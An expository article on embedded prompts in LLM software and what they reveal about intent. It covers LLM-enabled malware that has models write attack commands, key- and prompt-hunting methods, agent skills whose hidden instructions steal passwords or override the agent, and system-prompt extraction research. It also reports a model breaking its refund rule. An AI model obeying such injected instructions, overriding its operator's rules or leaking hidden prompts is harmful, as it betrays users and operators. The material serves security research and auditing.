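# Embedded prompts as evidence of intent in software that uses language models

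## Embedded prompts and the kinds of intent they may show

An embedded prompt is a set of natural-language instructions that a developer puts in a program to be sent to a language model. A large language model is a system, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers use one much like any other outside service. Their program sends a request and then uses the answer. Unlike requests to most other services, this one consists largely of ordinary sentences, so people who cannot read the surrounding code can still read it.

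Programs of this kind are now common. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, cite a report from the code-sharing site GitHub of 700,000 new projects that call language models, 178% more than the year before. They also add to the definition above that an embedded prompt "accepts variable inputs", so the same text can serve many customers or documents. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024) draws on interviews with 20 developers to argue that some prompts are programs. This is right in that a developer who edits the prompt changes what the software does. But prompts are otherwise very unlike programs, and the differences matter to anyone trying to learn from a prompt what the software is for.

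### A refund assistant

Take an invented shop that sells kettles online and uses a language model to answer customers who want to return one. Somewhere in its software is this text:

```
You are the returns assistant for {shop_name}.
You are talking to {customer_name}. Their order: {order_details}.
Our aim is to leave every customer with a kettle that works.
Offer a replacement first.
Offer a refund only if the customer asks twice.
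If the customer mentions an injury, ignore the rules above
and call hand_to_staff.
```

The curly brackets mark gaps that the program fills while it runs. Text with such gaps is called a prompt template. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) extracted 2,163 templates from open-source applications and found that most contain a directive (the task itself), usually along with some context, a required output format and a few constraints. A template found in a file is only part of what the model receives, and the rest can come from several sources. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) reproduces a template for finding data sets on the web in which one gap takes a value from the program's configuration, another the user's question, and a third a page of search results.

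Suppose a customer called Ruth writes that her kettle leaks and she wants her money back. The program looks up her order, fills the gaps in the template, adds her message and sends it all to the company that runs the model. The reply offers Ruth a replacement, and the program shows it on her screen. The filled template serves as a system prompt because it comes before everything Ruth writes. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) defines a system prompt as the standing instruction layer that a deployed model receives before any user turn. Not every embedded prompt has this role. The data-set template is sent once, and the exchange ends when one link comes back.

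Ruth asks for the money again. The program resends the conversation with the latest exchange added, and this time the reply contains a tool call. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes how tool calls work. The instructions list the available tools, the model writes a message addressed to one of them, and the program runs that tool and adds the result to the conversation as a new message. In Ruth's case, the model's message might be `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=34.00)`.

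The model only produces a line of text that names a function, and money moves only if the shop's own code then runs that function. A careful developer would add a check before it runs, such as one that blocks any refund larger than the price paid. So the sentences in the template are one part of the shop's refund logic, with ordinary code before and after them.

### The same rule as a sentence and as code

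The shop could have done without a model and written its refund rule in a programming language:

```
if (customer->refund_requests >= 2)
    offer_refund(customer);
```

A compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run, might translate those two lines into something like this:

```
cmp   dword ptr [rbx+0x1c], 1
jle   0x4012f0
mov   rdi, rbx
call  0x401b40
```

These four instructions compare the number stored 28 bytes into a record with 1. If the number is no larger, they skip ahead; otherwise, they pass the record to the routine at address 401b40. A competent analyst can see that something happens once a count reaches two, but the instructions no longer show that the rule is about a customer asking for a refund. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026), a review of methods for working back from compiled programs, notes that names, comments and much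 information about data types often disappear or survive only in part, and that in general nobody can recover the unique original. *SoK* (2026), a second review, attributes the difficulty to the fact that different source programs can compile to the same code. For example, a rule that locks an account after two failed logins could compile to exactly the same four instructions. To tell a refund from a lockout, the analyst would have to look elsewhere, perhaps at what the routine at 401b40 does.

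A compiler can drop a variable name such as `refund_requests` because the processor doesn't use it, but the model needs the words of a prompt. Those words therefore reach the finished product more or less as written, unless the developer takes steps to hide them.

A prompt's wording conveys information that compiled rules do not. The kettle template gives a goal (a working kettle), a priority (injuries before everything else) and an order of preference between two remedies. Model providers encourage developers to include such information. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Prompt engineering*, suggests opening with a description of the assistant's purpose and high-level goals. *Prompting best practices*, the equivalent guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends giving reasons as well. Its example replaces a bare ban on ellipses with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine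 will read the reply aloud and cannot pronounce them. The explanation shows a reader that the product speaks its replies, which compiled code that deleted every ellipsis would not reveal.

In one large body of prompts, developers did not follow the advice very often. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, analysed the instruction files that software projects write for coding agents, which are programs that use a model to write and change code. Most sets of instructions (82.9%) included a reason somewhere, but 74.0% of the individual directives had none. The kettle shop's refund sentence has none either. The shop may want to save money, or it may have noticed that people ask for refunds by reflex and are happier with a new kettle. The sentence fits both explanations, and the aim stated two lines above it makes the kinder one only a little more natural.

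One advantage of the compiled rule is that its meaning is fixed. The prompt leaves unclear what counts as asking twice. Ruth might write "I want a refund. Please, just refund me" in a single message. She might write that she is sending the kettle back and calling her bank, without using the word "refund". She might have asked once last week. A programmer has to settle these cases, because `refund_requests` must go up at a definite moment, such as when a customer presses a particular button. The code also settles what happens after the second request. Strictly, "only if" rules out a refund before that request but leaves open whether one must follow it, whereas the code does offer one. Most people, and perhaps a model, would read the sentence as meaning both, but they would be adding the second meaning themselves.

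In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn customer-service policies into fixed rules that block or allow each tool call. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could proceed. A human clerk would never have read the clause that way. Code is therefore not necessarily more faithful to an instruction's intent than the original sentence, because it has to settle details that the sentence leaves to the reader's good sense, and it may settle them wrongly.

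The other advantage is that the compiled branch goes the same way every time once the count is two. A sentence in a prompt influences the reply but doesn't determine it. OpenAI calls its models' output non-deterministic and advises developers to tie their product to one dated version of a model and to build tests of how their prompts perform.

A refund case in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) shows the difference. A retail assistant's system prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card asked for the money to go to a PayPal account, and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted the transfer. Anyone who had read only the prompt would have expected it to refuse. When the researchers wrote the same rule as a formal check on the tool call, the assistant refused and passed the case to a person. This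 is a single scenario, and newer models have since replaced the one tested, so it doesn't show how often a current assistant would break such a rule.

### Where the sentences sit

Who can read the template depends largely on where the shop's software stores it. Developers commonly keep prompts in variables, functions or configuration settings, as *Prompting in the Wild* describes. If those are part of an app that customers download, the download includes the prompts. The kettle shop would more probably keep its template on a server. Ruth's browser would then send only her message, the server would add the rest of the prompt, and nothing on her computer would contain the refund rule.

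For a time developers could also store a prompt with OpenAI and have their program call it by an identifier, which left no prompt text in the program. OpenAI now tells developers to keep prompts in their application code, where they go through the same review and testing as the rest of the code, and it scheduled the stored-prompt service to close on 30 November 2026. As a result, more companies will probably have a dated history of their prompts' wording.

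Coding agents have also made it common to keep prompts in a text file among a project's source code, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. An agent reads the file before it starts work. Zarzycki found at least one of the two files in 6,006 of 22,854 popular and active projects on GitHub (26.3%), and the files had a median length of 818 words. The people who write these files are often instructing an agent that a different company built.

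Some text comes from the model provider. OpenAI may insert its own messages into a conversation, and the product's developers may not know that these messages exist.

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, use the term "prompt stack" for the layers of instruction from model provider, application developer and user that act together on one model. Each party may see only some of the layers. Providers try to settle conflicts in advance by ranking the layers. In the October 2025 version of its specification, OpenAI ranks root rules highest, and nobody can override them. They are followed by system instructions (OpenAI's own), developer instructions, user instructions, and finally guidelines that context alone can displace. OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages and calls the application developer's text a developer message, while in Anthropic's interface that text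 goes into a field called `system`. Patsakis and colleagues use "system prompt" in a wider sense that covers both.

Under this ranking, if Ruth writes that her first message should count as two requests, the shop's sentence outranks hers. But suppose the provider has inserted a message requiring assistants to mention any refund that the law guarantees. If the model follows the ranking, Ruth hears about her refund straight away, although nobody at the shop has changed the template. An auditor with the shop's complete, genuine template would still lack the instruction that explained the result.

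### Three things called intent

Imagine that Ruth now complains that the shop intends to wear customers down until they give up. What would make her right?

She might mean that the instruction's wording shows this purpose. This is the *stated purpose*, the thing to do or the reason for doing it that the wording itself gives. Sometimes it is clear without knowing who wrote the instruction. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an instruction from a commercial product that reads "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." The kettle template contains nothing as damning as that.

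Ruth might mean instead that somebody at the shop wanted customers to give up. That is a claim about a particular person's state of mind. The person is most likely whoever typed the sentence, but it could be the manager who asked for it, and the sentence may have no author in the ordinary sense. About a third of the instruction sets whose history Zarzycki could trace bore marks of a generator, a tool, text shared with other projects, or creation with an AI system's help. These marks do not establish which words a machine wrote, and four in five sets changed after their creation, so a person or a tool usually revised them. Still, the presence of a sentence in the file is weaker evidence that a person meant it than it may seem.

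Or she might mean only that the assistant wears people down. This is *behaviour*, and calling it intent is imprecise, though people often talk about machines that way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model's behaviour can differ from its written instructions. It calls the company's specification "an interface, not an implementation" and lists reasons why models depart from the text. For instance, training may lag behind a revision, or a model may have learned to give the right answers for unintended reasons and so go wrong in a new situation. Monitoring and other parts of the product outside the model also affect what users encounter.

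The stated aim, the motive and the effect on customers can all differ. The manager might write the refund sentence purely to save money, while the model regularly offers upset customers the refund at once. The stated aim is then a working kettle, the motive is thrift, and customers find the shop generous. If the sentence were instead "Give every customer the refund they are owed", but a fault in the payment code made the first attempt always fail, everyone would have to ask twice even though no sentence requires it. Evidence of whether anybody wanted that would have to come from emails and bug reports.

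Patsakis and colleagues found that 407 prompts, mostly leaked or reconstructed, consist largely of operating instructions. They decline to treat the leaked ones as evidence of any vendor's true policy or of how any deployed model behaves. Public authorities have been less cautious. In the policy documents that Neumann and colleagues examined, they tend to assume that prompt text both reveals intent and predicts behaviour. Either assumption may hold in a particular case. The question is when readable text supports each of three conclusions: what an instruction is for, what a person wanted, and what the software will do.

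## Finding prompts inside program files

Suppose the kettle shop puts its returns assistant in a phone app that contacts the model's provider directly instead of going through the shop's server. Every downloaded copy of the app then has to include the template, since the model has no other source for the shop's refund rules. Each copy also has to include an API key, the credential a program presents to use a company's model, since the provider needs an account to charge.

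An analyst can search for either the key or the prompt. Providers often give their keys a recognisable format, and a prompt is ordinary language in a file that consists mostly of other things. Scanning a large enough collection of files will turn up the kettle shop's app, along with other programs built the same way, even if the analyst has never heard of the shop.

Malware researchers have a particular reason to look for prompts in program files. LLM-enabled malware calls a language model while it runs and can have the model write its harmful commands then, so a scanner that looks for known harmful commands may find none in the file. But the program still depends on a prompt to get those commands, and the prompt is usually readable in the file. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, treat this dependence as a basic flaw in the design of much of this malware.

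### Searching for keys

Both researchers presented the work of SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, which SentinelLABS published in September 2025, describes one search for keys and another for prompts.

For the first, the team wrote rules that match the fixed parts of API keys. Anthropic's current keys all begin with the same few characters. OpenAI's contain the string `T3BlbkFJ`, which is "OpenAI" in the Base64 encoding and very rarely occurs by chance. The team ran its rules over a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus products.

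The rules matched more than 7,000 files, which contained over 6,000 different keys. Almost all the files were harmless. Some developers had probably left a key in by mistake, and others had probably included one on purpose without thinking about who might read it. Some companies may have uploaded internal software to VirusTotal by accident. About half the files were Android apps.

The malicious files also needed sorting, because some had been harmless applications until somebody infected them, and the model played no part in the attack. One Android app was ransomware (software that locks a victim's files or device and demands payment) that posed as a chat assistant. Another copied an OpenAI key to the phone's clipboard 50 times in a loop, and the researchers could not say why.

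SentinelLABS had thousands of files to examine, so it grouped those that shared the same API keys and started with the files that contained the most keys. Known malware had carried several keys so that it would keep working if a provider cancelled one, whereas an ordinary app has little reason to do so. The method worked, but the team found it slow because someone still had to work out what each group was for.

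This kind of search also depends on which keys the rules cover. Delamotte mentions credentials for OpenAI and Anthropic in the abstract for the conference talk *LLM Malware In the Wild*. A rule limited to those two companies' keys would miss a program that used another company's service.

### Searching for prompts

In its second search, SentinelLABS looked for the prompts themselves. Many model services expect a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role such as "system" or "user". These labels appear in the file next to the prompt text, so SentinelLABS searched programs and scripts for them and for other common prompt structures. When it found a prompt, it tried to extract the text and had a language model score it as malicious or benign. The researchers then skimmed the prompts rated most malicious.

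They call this approach especially successful. It led them to tools for breaking into networks, generators of attack code and many imitations of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. It also led them to software whose purpose is harder to judge, such as an assistant for penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. One program prompted a model to add a named vulnerability to secure code. An attacker could use that to sabotage software, or a researcher could produce test cases for a tool that looks for vulnerabilities.

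SentinelLABS gives no error rates for the scoring, and when malicious prompts are rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Take an invented collection of 10,000 prompts, 50 of them malicious, and a classifier that is right 95% of the time on each kind:

| Invented example | Flagged as malicious | Passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| 50 malicious prompts | 48 | 2 |
| 9,950 harmless prompts | 498 | 9,452 |

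The classifier flags 546 prompts, of which about one in eleven is malicious. The flags are still useful to an analyst, who has 546 prompts to read instead of 10,000. But a regulator who published the number of flags as the number of malicious programs would greatly overstate the problem. To improve, the classifier would mainly have to flag fewer harmless prompts. If it were right about 99.9% of those, it would raise only about 10 false alarms and still find the same 48 malicious ones.

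SentinelLABS sensibly used its scores only to set the order in which people reviewed and judged the programs. But the model may have scored some malicious prompts as harmless, which would have put them last in that order. To find out how many, someone would have to read a random sample of the prompts it scored as harmless.

### LameHug

In July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported a program called LameHug, which other researchers call PROMPTSTEAL. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) identifies its user as APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, and describes the case as the first in which Google's analysts saw malware query a language model during a live operation. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* links the program to APT28 with only moderate confidence.

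The attackers sent LameHug as an email attachment that posed as an AI image generator. According to Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*, one sample did generate images from the user's descriptions through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while a separate part of the program ran the harmful queries.

The harmful queries went to an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also through Hugging Face. One prompt was a request for Windows commands that would collect details of the computer and its network in a text file. Another was for commands that would copy office documents and PDFs from the user's folders to a single place. Neither contained any mention of theft, and a system administrator preparing to replace an old computer might make similar requests.

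LameHug ran whatever commands the language model returned, without checking them, and sent the results to a server the attackers controlled. Google's analysts worked out from the prompts what the program was meant to collect, but they needed the surrounding code and details of how people had received the program to know that this was theft.

Together, the LameHug samples contained 284 different Hugging Face keys. SentinelLABS traced them to a collection of leaked credentials that had surfaced in 2023, about two years before anyone discovered the malware. The keys therefore belonged to other people's accounts, and an investigator who asks a provider who owns a key may get the name of a victim. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a thriving black market in stolen keys, which thieves supply partly by taking keys from badly secured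 AI tools.

### MalTerminal

SentinelLABS's search for keys also found a Windows program and several related scripts that nobody had reported before. The team named the set MalTerminal, after the program's file name. The program offers its user a choice between ransomware and a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone send commands to a computer remotely. It then uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the code for the chosen option.

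MalTerminal contained a web address for OpenAI's service that the company had deprecated in early November 2023. SentinelLABS inferred that the program probably predates the deprecation, which would make it the earliest known LLM-enabled malware. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since programmers sometimes copy outdated addresses from old examples.

MalTerminal's menu includes "Ransomware", and SentinelLABS listed the program's purpose as "Malware". Yet the researchers did not decide what its author intended. Some of the scripts found with it belonged to a defensive tool called FalconShield, which asks GPT whether a Python file is malicious and can write a report on it. The researchers also found no sign that anyone had used MalTerminal against a victim, sold it or tried to distribute it.

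They considered two explanations reasonable. The author might have been building a proof of concept for malware, or a tool for a red team, a group that attacks an organisation at its own request to test its defences. Either would need to produce working ransomware, so the code and prompts could be the same. A contract with a client or a message to a buyer might have shown which explanation was right, but programmers don't normally put such things in a program file.

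SentinelLABS was right to leave open whether the program's developer meant to harm anyone, because the files contain evidence for both answers. The word "Malware" in its list describes what the program can do, which the files show adequately. PromptLock, which the security company ESET announced as the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a university research project.

### Programs that carry only a key or only a prompt

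Not every program needs both a key and a prompt, and some exceptions were already in use in 2025. QUIETVAULT, described in Google's 2025 report, steals developers' credentials. It contains a prompt, but it uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. It can therefore use the victim's own access to a model, so a search for keys could easily miss it.

According to Decipher's *Google* (2025), Microsoft researchers found that the SesameOp malware used an OpenAI service only to pick up commands that its operators had left there. The account behind its key had made only a few calls to the service and had not otherwise used OpenAI's models. A search for keys might find SesameOp, but the malware needed no prompt because it didn't use a model to process anything.

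Some programs can do without a key because attackers use free public services that don't require one, as Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* notes. Malware authors could also keep the key out of the file by making the model calls from their own server. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* predicts that some will, though its researchers found that authors were still putting keys in their programs. They counted more than 1,000 malicious files on VirusTotal that call a language model. This count doesn't establish that the model contributed to the harm, as SentinelLABS's infected applications show.

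Sometimes the model contributes very little to the program. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described three similar information-stealing programs that include calls to an OpenAI model, and called their AI features illusory. Another program in the same study made real use of its model, sending it a description of the infected computer and asking whether to go ahead with the attack.

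An attacker can also have a model write the code beforehand, so that the finished program doesn't need to call one. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* points out that the attackers it studied could have generated their code in advance, tested it and packed it into the malware. Instead, their malware called a model while it ran. These calls sometimes failed, partly because the model's safeguards blocked the request, and they probably left records with the AI companies. Malware made in advance would contain no key or prompt, even if a model had written all of it.

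### Harmless words in harmful programs

A search can also find a prompt that looks harmless even though the program is malicious. Google's analysts found one such program, HONESTCUE, in September 2025. It prompts Google's Gemini model to write a short piece of code that downloads and runs a file, then uses that code to install more malware. Plenty of ordinary software also downloads and runs files, for instance to update itself. One of HONESTCUE's prompts is only a request for a program that prints a greeting, presumably as a test.

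Google's analysts judged the prompt "not malicious in its own right". A classifier given only the prompt should pass it. That would be an error only because of the surrounding code, so better training on prompts would not help much. The analyst also needs to read the code to learn what the program does with the model's reply.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how PROMPTSPY, an Android program that gives an attacker control of a phone, uses Gemini. The program sends Gemini a description of everything on the phone's screen, along with a built-in prompt to work out where the buttons are. Gemini returns an action and a position, such as a tap at a certain point, and the program performs the action as though a finger had touched the screen.

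That prompt does not include the purpose of the taps, which a separate part of the program adds to the end as a "User Goal". Without the goal, the instructions would suit a tool that helps people with limited movement use a phone. Google's analysts inferred from this separation that the developers probably wanted to use the program for several kinds of task. Templates in lawful software have gaps too, and the missing words may again be the most important. An analyst would learn much less from the kettle template if `{shop_name}` were followed by `{refund_policy}` instead of the refund rules.

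PROMPTSPY also comes with a Gemini key, but its operators can replace that key remotely while the program is running, so cancelling the key found in the file might not stop it.

Intent is easier to identify in PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google found in June 2025. It contains a key for Gemini and a prompt that openly asks for code to evade antivirus software. Its author had switched off the function that would install the new code, and the version Google examined could not compromise a victim's device. Google's analysts still thought it was clear that the author wanted a script that keeps changing itself, because the program contained that function and already saved the model's replies to a log file. They classified the program as experimental, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with it.

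### How much of this malware reaches anyone

Collections of suspicious files include many that no attacker has used. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examines 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, only 12 of which had appeared on the computers of Palo Alto Networks' customers. Most of the others were demonstrations, tests of security products, or conventional malware with the name of an AI product attached.

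The researchers could often recognise a demonstration from details outside any prompt. Some samples attacked only the computer they were running on, some kept detailed logs that a real attacker would have turned off, and some demanded a ransom at a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money. These details come closer than a prompt to answering the question left open in the case of MalTerminal, because they concern what the author was prepared to let happen.

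Unit 42's count of 12 includes samples that merely had "ChatGPT" in the file name, and Unit 42 describes none of the 12 as calling a model while running. Seven were versions of a ransomware program that a model had probably helped to write. The customer data also ended in June 2025, a month before CERT-UA reported LameHug, so the study is weak evidence of how common LLM-enabled malware was by the time the study was published.

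By late 2026 attackers were using models much more heavily. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google's analysts found an unprotected server running a system called exploit_agent. The system compared web applications before and after a security update, used several language models to look for the flaw that the update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it without human involvement. A comment in Russian in its configuration file described the API keys as "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)".

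The note beside the keys is about as direct as written evidence of purpose gets. It has some advantage over a prompt as evidence because it was written for a person, so nobody had to word it to make a model cooperate. The server also held data stolen from victims. MalTerminal's menu was just as explicit, but its files came with a defensive tool and there was no sign of victims.

Google's analysts also saw several groups of attackers use open-source tools made for penetration testing. The FBI warned in November 2026 that attackers had been using one of these tools, ARTEX, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August. A criminal can download the same copy, with the same prompts, as a tester who has a client's permission, so searching the files can't distinguish the two.

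### Repositories and skill packages

Finding prompts in lawful software is often much easier, because many developers publish their source code. Mao and colleagues took their templates from open-source applications, and Zarzycki could find instruction files for coding agents by filename alone. Repositories also usually keep earlier versions, which show when a prompt's wording changed. In a phone app, the prompt may be readable, but the surrounding code has often been compiled, and the app doesn't include a version history.

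An agent skill is a small software package, much of it written in ordinary language, that an AI agent uses to do a particular task. It typically contains some code, a short metadata file describing the package, and a file called SKILL.md with plain-language instructions for when and how to use the skill. An installed skill can read files, run commands and contact other services with whatever access the agent has.

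Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Trust No Skill*, audited all 49,943 skills in the public registry for OpenClaw, an AI agent, to find out whether each one behaved as described. They did not need to search for the prompts, since the package format specifies their location.

For the comparison, they listed 29 capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They compiled one set of capabilities from each skill's metadata and descriptions, using a language model to read the prose and requiring it to quote the words that supported each claim. They compiled a second set from what the code and instructions would do. A mismatch meant that a skill either had a capability it didn't declare or declared one it didn't use.

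A skill might offer to convert currencies while its instructions tell the agent to read the user's saved passwords and send them to a website. An analyst who read only the description would see a currency converter, but the audit would flag the skill because its instructions mention passwords and its description does not. The audit would not flag a skill that openly declared that it collected passwords and sent them away, because it tests whether a skill discloses its capabilities rather than whether those capabilities are harmless.

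Wu and colleagues found at least one mismatch between description and behaviour in 80.0% of the skills. They used fixed rules and a language model to sort 163,754 mismatches by cause, and attributed 81.1% to oversight by developers and 18.9% to hostile intent. Bad documentation was the most common cause. If this sorting is right, a regulator who treated every mismatch as deception would be wrong about four times in five.

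Combinations of capabilities were more informative than single ones. Many legitimate programs read files or send data over a network, but a skill that reads a secret, encodes it and sends it out without declaring any of this deserves a closer look. The researchers found chains of suspicious steps in 2,490 skills, or 5.0% of the registry, and recommended that someone review each one.

The kind of mismatch also mattered. The classifier attributed only 10% of undeclared file operations to hostile intent, but 96% of undeclared instructions written to manipulate the agent. This makes sense because a developer can easily forget to mention that a skill saves a temporary file, but it is hard to accidentally write an instruction to override the agent's other instructions.

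Still, these percentages are based on the classifier's output, and Wu and colleagues describe the flagged skills as candidates for review that nobody had confirmed by running them. The 96% may partly reflect a model's tendency to label any sentence that sounds like an attack as hostile. Wu and colleagues also warn that someone who knew the method could write a description to confuse the model that classifies it.

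## Obtaining prompts kept on a company's servers

Searching program files doesn't help when the prompt stays on a company's server, as most commercial prompts do and the kettle shop's probably would. An outsider may still get the template if the shop publishes it, a contract or a court obliges the shop to hand it over, or somebody leaks it. Otherwise, the outsider can try to recover it by querying the assistant, which researchers call prompt extraction.

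| Route | Completeness | Reliability | Legal risk for the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Whatever the company chooses to release | Good for the wording, as long as the company keeps the text up to date | Very low |
| Contract or legal order | As much as the contract or order covers | High, since a false disclosure can bring penalties | Low, but usually with limits on repeating the text |
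| Leak | Anything from one sentence to a whole folder | Depends on a source whom nobody may be able to question | Varies with how the source got the text |
| Extraction | Usually partial, and often a paraphrase | Uncertain without a true copy for comparison | Unsettled |

Some AI companies publish the system prompts of their own chatbots, but a retailer with a chatbot has little reason to. A company that does publish its prompts can release the main instructions and leave out other parts, such as the descriptions of the tools, and a reader with no other copy would not notice.

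A contract is better for an auditor because it can require the company to provide earlier versions of the prompt, their dates and the code that fills in the prompt's blanks. The company will probably want a confidentiality clause in return, so the auditor may find a damning sentence and be unable to quote it publicly.

Enough prompts have leaked that researchers use public collections of them as test material. But some prompts described as leaks were originally obtained by extraction, and these are only as reliable as the extraction method used.

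### Why a model can reveal its prompt

A model writes each reply from all the text it has received, including the prompt. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), which opened a lawsuit over prompt extraction, gives the example of a model that receives, as a single command, a customer's order number and the instruction to report that order's status. Since the model can repeat the order number in its reply, it can repeat the instruction too. Whether it does depends on its training, any instruction to keep the prompt confidential, and any filter that checks replies before the customer sees them.

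An observer can also infer some of a prompt's instructions from the assistant's replies. If the assistant offers a replacement to every customer who asks for a refund, the observer can guess that the prompt tells it to. But this guess only describes how the assistant behaves, and the actual wording might give a reason for the rule that nobody could infer from the replies.

A model may also invent a prompt. Models are good at writing plausible instructions for an assistant, so a convincing text may differ greatly from what the developer wrote. Researchers therefore need a way to score the prompts they recover for accuracy.

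### How researchers score a recovered prompt

The strictest measure is *exact match*. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, count a recovery as exact if every sentence of the true prompt appears in it word for word. This measure rejects some good recoveries, because one wrong capital letter or extra space makes a sentence fail.

To catch those cases, they also measure *overlap of words*. They find the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divide its length by the length of the true prompt. A score of 90% or more counts as an approximate match. (Strictly, they count tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.)

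The kettle template has 53 words, counting each gap as one. Suppose somebody recovers all of it except "only" and "twice", so that the refund rule reads "Offer a refund if the customer asks." The recovered text has 51 of the 53 words, or 96%, which is comfortably an approximate match, even though Ruth's complaint is entirely about the two missing words.

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a standard measure of word overlap scores a text with the opposite meaning above a fair paraphrase. The true instruction tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A text that tells the agent to refuse to do all three scores 84 out of 100, while a fair paraphrase in a different format scores 27.

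Measures of *similarity of meaning* are supposed to solve this problem. A separate model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, and reaches 1 when they point the same way. A paraphrase can score well, but so can a different text on the same subject. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the hidden prompt belonged to a warehouse's stock-control assistant. One extraction method obtained only an empty stock report, with a note that the assistant lacked the information to answer. This output scored 83 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, presumably because the report used the format that the prompt prescribed.

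Li and colleagues add their own measure, the share of the prompt's key terms that appear in the recovered text. These terms include the assistant's role, its specialist vocabulary and the limits on its behaviour. This measure also has a gap, since it doesn't penalise additions. Their own method recovered every key term of the warehouse prompt, along with the rule for stock below ten units, but it also added duties concerning supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance that weren't in the original. An auditor who trusted that text would credit the company with a concern for compliance that was absent from its prompt.

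### From short prompts to agents

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models, all now obsolete, with prompts from three collections. Because they had set the prompts themselves, they could check every result. They recovered at least an approximate version of more than half of the prompts from every model. For GPT-4, they recovered 63% exactly and 86% approximately. The two rates could differ widely. For one version of Vicuna, an open model, they were 43% and 94%.

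The researchers also looked at how an outsider without a copy of the true prompt could tell whether an extracted one was right. They extracted each prompt several times and trained a second model to judge this from how well the versions agreed. When the model was confident, its judgments were usually more than 90% accurate. But the prompts were mostly short. One collection consisted of ordinary users' requests, such as one for a haiku about a programming language, and left out anything longer than 256 tokens.

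Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, let a coding agent choose how to get the prompt from each model. In January 2026 they tried it on 41 commercially available models and reported success with all of them. A single request was enough for 33.

Success here did not mean a match with the true prompt, which the researchers seldom had. They compared the model's answers with one another and counted a success if the average similarity of meaning was at least 0.7. The result depends heavily on that threshold:

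| Required consistency | Models counted as successes |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 90% |
| 0.80 | 73% |
| 0.85 | 46% |

Zheng and colleagues checked this method in three ways. They compared the prompt they recovered from xAI's Grok chatbot with the one xAI had published, and the similarity was 0.89. They also compared the prompt they recovered for part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a version that other people had taken from the program's files, and the similarity was 0.94. Finally, they found that the recovered prompts had the kind of structure that earlier research describes. This is much weaker evidence, because a model that invented a prompt would probably give it the usual structure too.

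They also tried two coding tools whose prompts anyone can read in the source code, and scored 0.87 and 0.67. In tests with known prompts, consistency correlated strongly with accuracy (0.94), which is good evidence that agreement between answers is a sign of accuracy when there is a substantial prompt to recover.

It is less clear that all 41 models had a hidden system prompt. The researchers reached them through a service for developers, who normally supply the system prompt themselves. A model without a hidden prompt could still describe itself consistently because of its training. The researchers classed 68% of their recoveries as weak, meaning they contained little beyond the model's identity and general commitments to being helpful, honest and harmless. Only the recovery from Grok, 2% of the total, was verbatim.

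Consistency is weak evidence that a model's answer is true. When asked who made them, eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those were wrong every time, however the researchers asked.

Li and colleagues studied prompts more like those in current products. They assembled 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from a simple role of about 100 tokens to real products' instructions of more than 4,000. They gave these to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and tried to extract them with an existing method. The method's scores fell gradually from level to level on all five measures. Length and structure cannot explain the whole decline, because the fourth level added defences against extraction, but the scores were already falling before that level.

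Recovery fell again when only the model's final answer was visible, as in many products. An agent may show its user even less, for example only the buttons it presses.

The researchers then designed a stronger method and tested it on six agents that operate phones, websites or desktop computers:

| Agent | Similarity of meaning (out of 100) | Key terms recovered |
|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | 82 | 77% |
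| Agent-S | 87 | 35% |
| AppAgent | 83 | 33% |
| BrowserUse | 86 | 27% |
| UFO | 79 | 17% |
| SeeAct | 78 | 4% |

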